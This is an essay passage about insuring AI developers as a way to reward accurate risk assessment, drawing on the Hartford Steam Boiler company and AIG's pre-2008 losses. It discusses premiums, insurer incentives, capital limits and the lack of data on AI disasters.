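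Insurance could discourage both understating and exaggerating risk, which few other arrangements for auditors do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $10 million. An insurer that estimates the chance at 0.5% and charges $6 million will lose $4 million a year on average, while one that estimates 2% and charges $21 million will lose the customer to a competitor that charges $11 million.

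The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is a respectable precedent. It was founded in 1866, when exploding boilers killed many Americans. It inspected the boilers it insured and spent much of its income on the inspections, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. Boilers were well suited to insurance because there were thousands of them, they exploded often enough for the company to learn from experience, and one explosion did not cause the next.

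Insurers still depend on the problem in one respect, because their industry would shrink if AI became completely safe. Once a premium is fixed, an insurer gains from every accident it prevents, but over the years lower risk means lower premiums. Competition makes it hard for one insurer to hold back a remedy, since a rival could use it to offer a lower price. This protection would be weaker if only two or three companies were willing to insure AI.

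A more serious difficulty is that an insurer can lose no more than it has. If a company with $5 billion in capital insures against a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the other $95 billion falls on the victims or the state. The insurer therefore has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes, the ones that most concern AI evaluators. Before 2008, American International Group (AIG) sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. It misjudged the risk even though it stood to lose heavily, and the US government had to rescue it.

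Insurers also lack a long record of AI disasters to base prices on. Some have asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly. A law that made cover compulsory would have to cap the amount or provide state support for the largest losses, and either step would give insurers less reason to inspect carefully.
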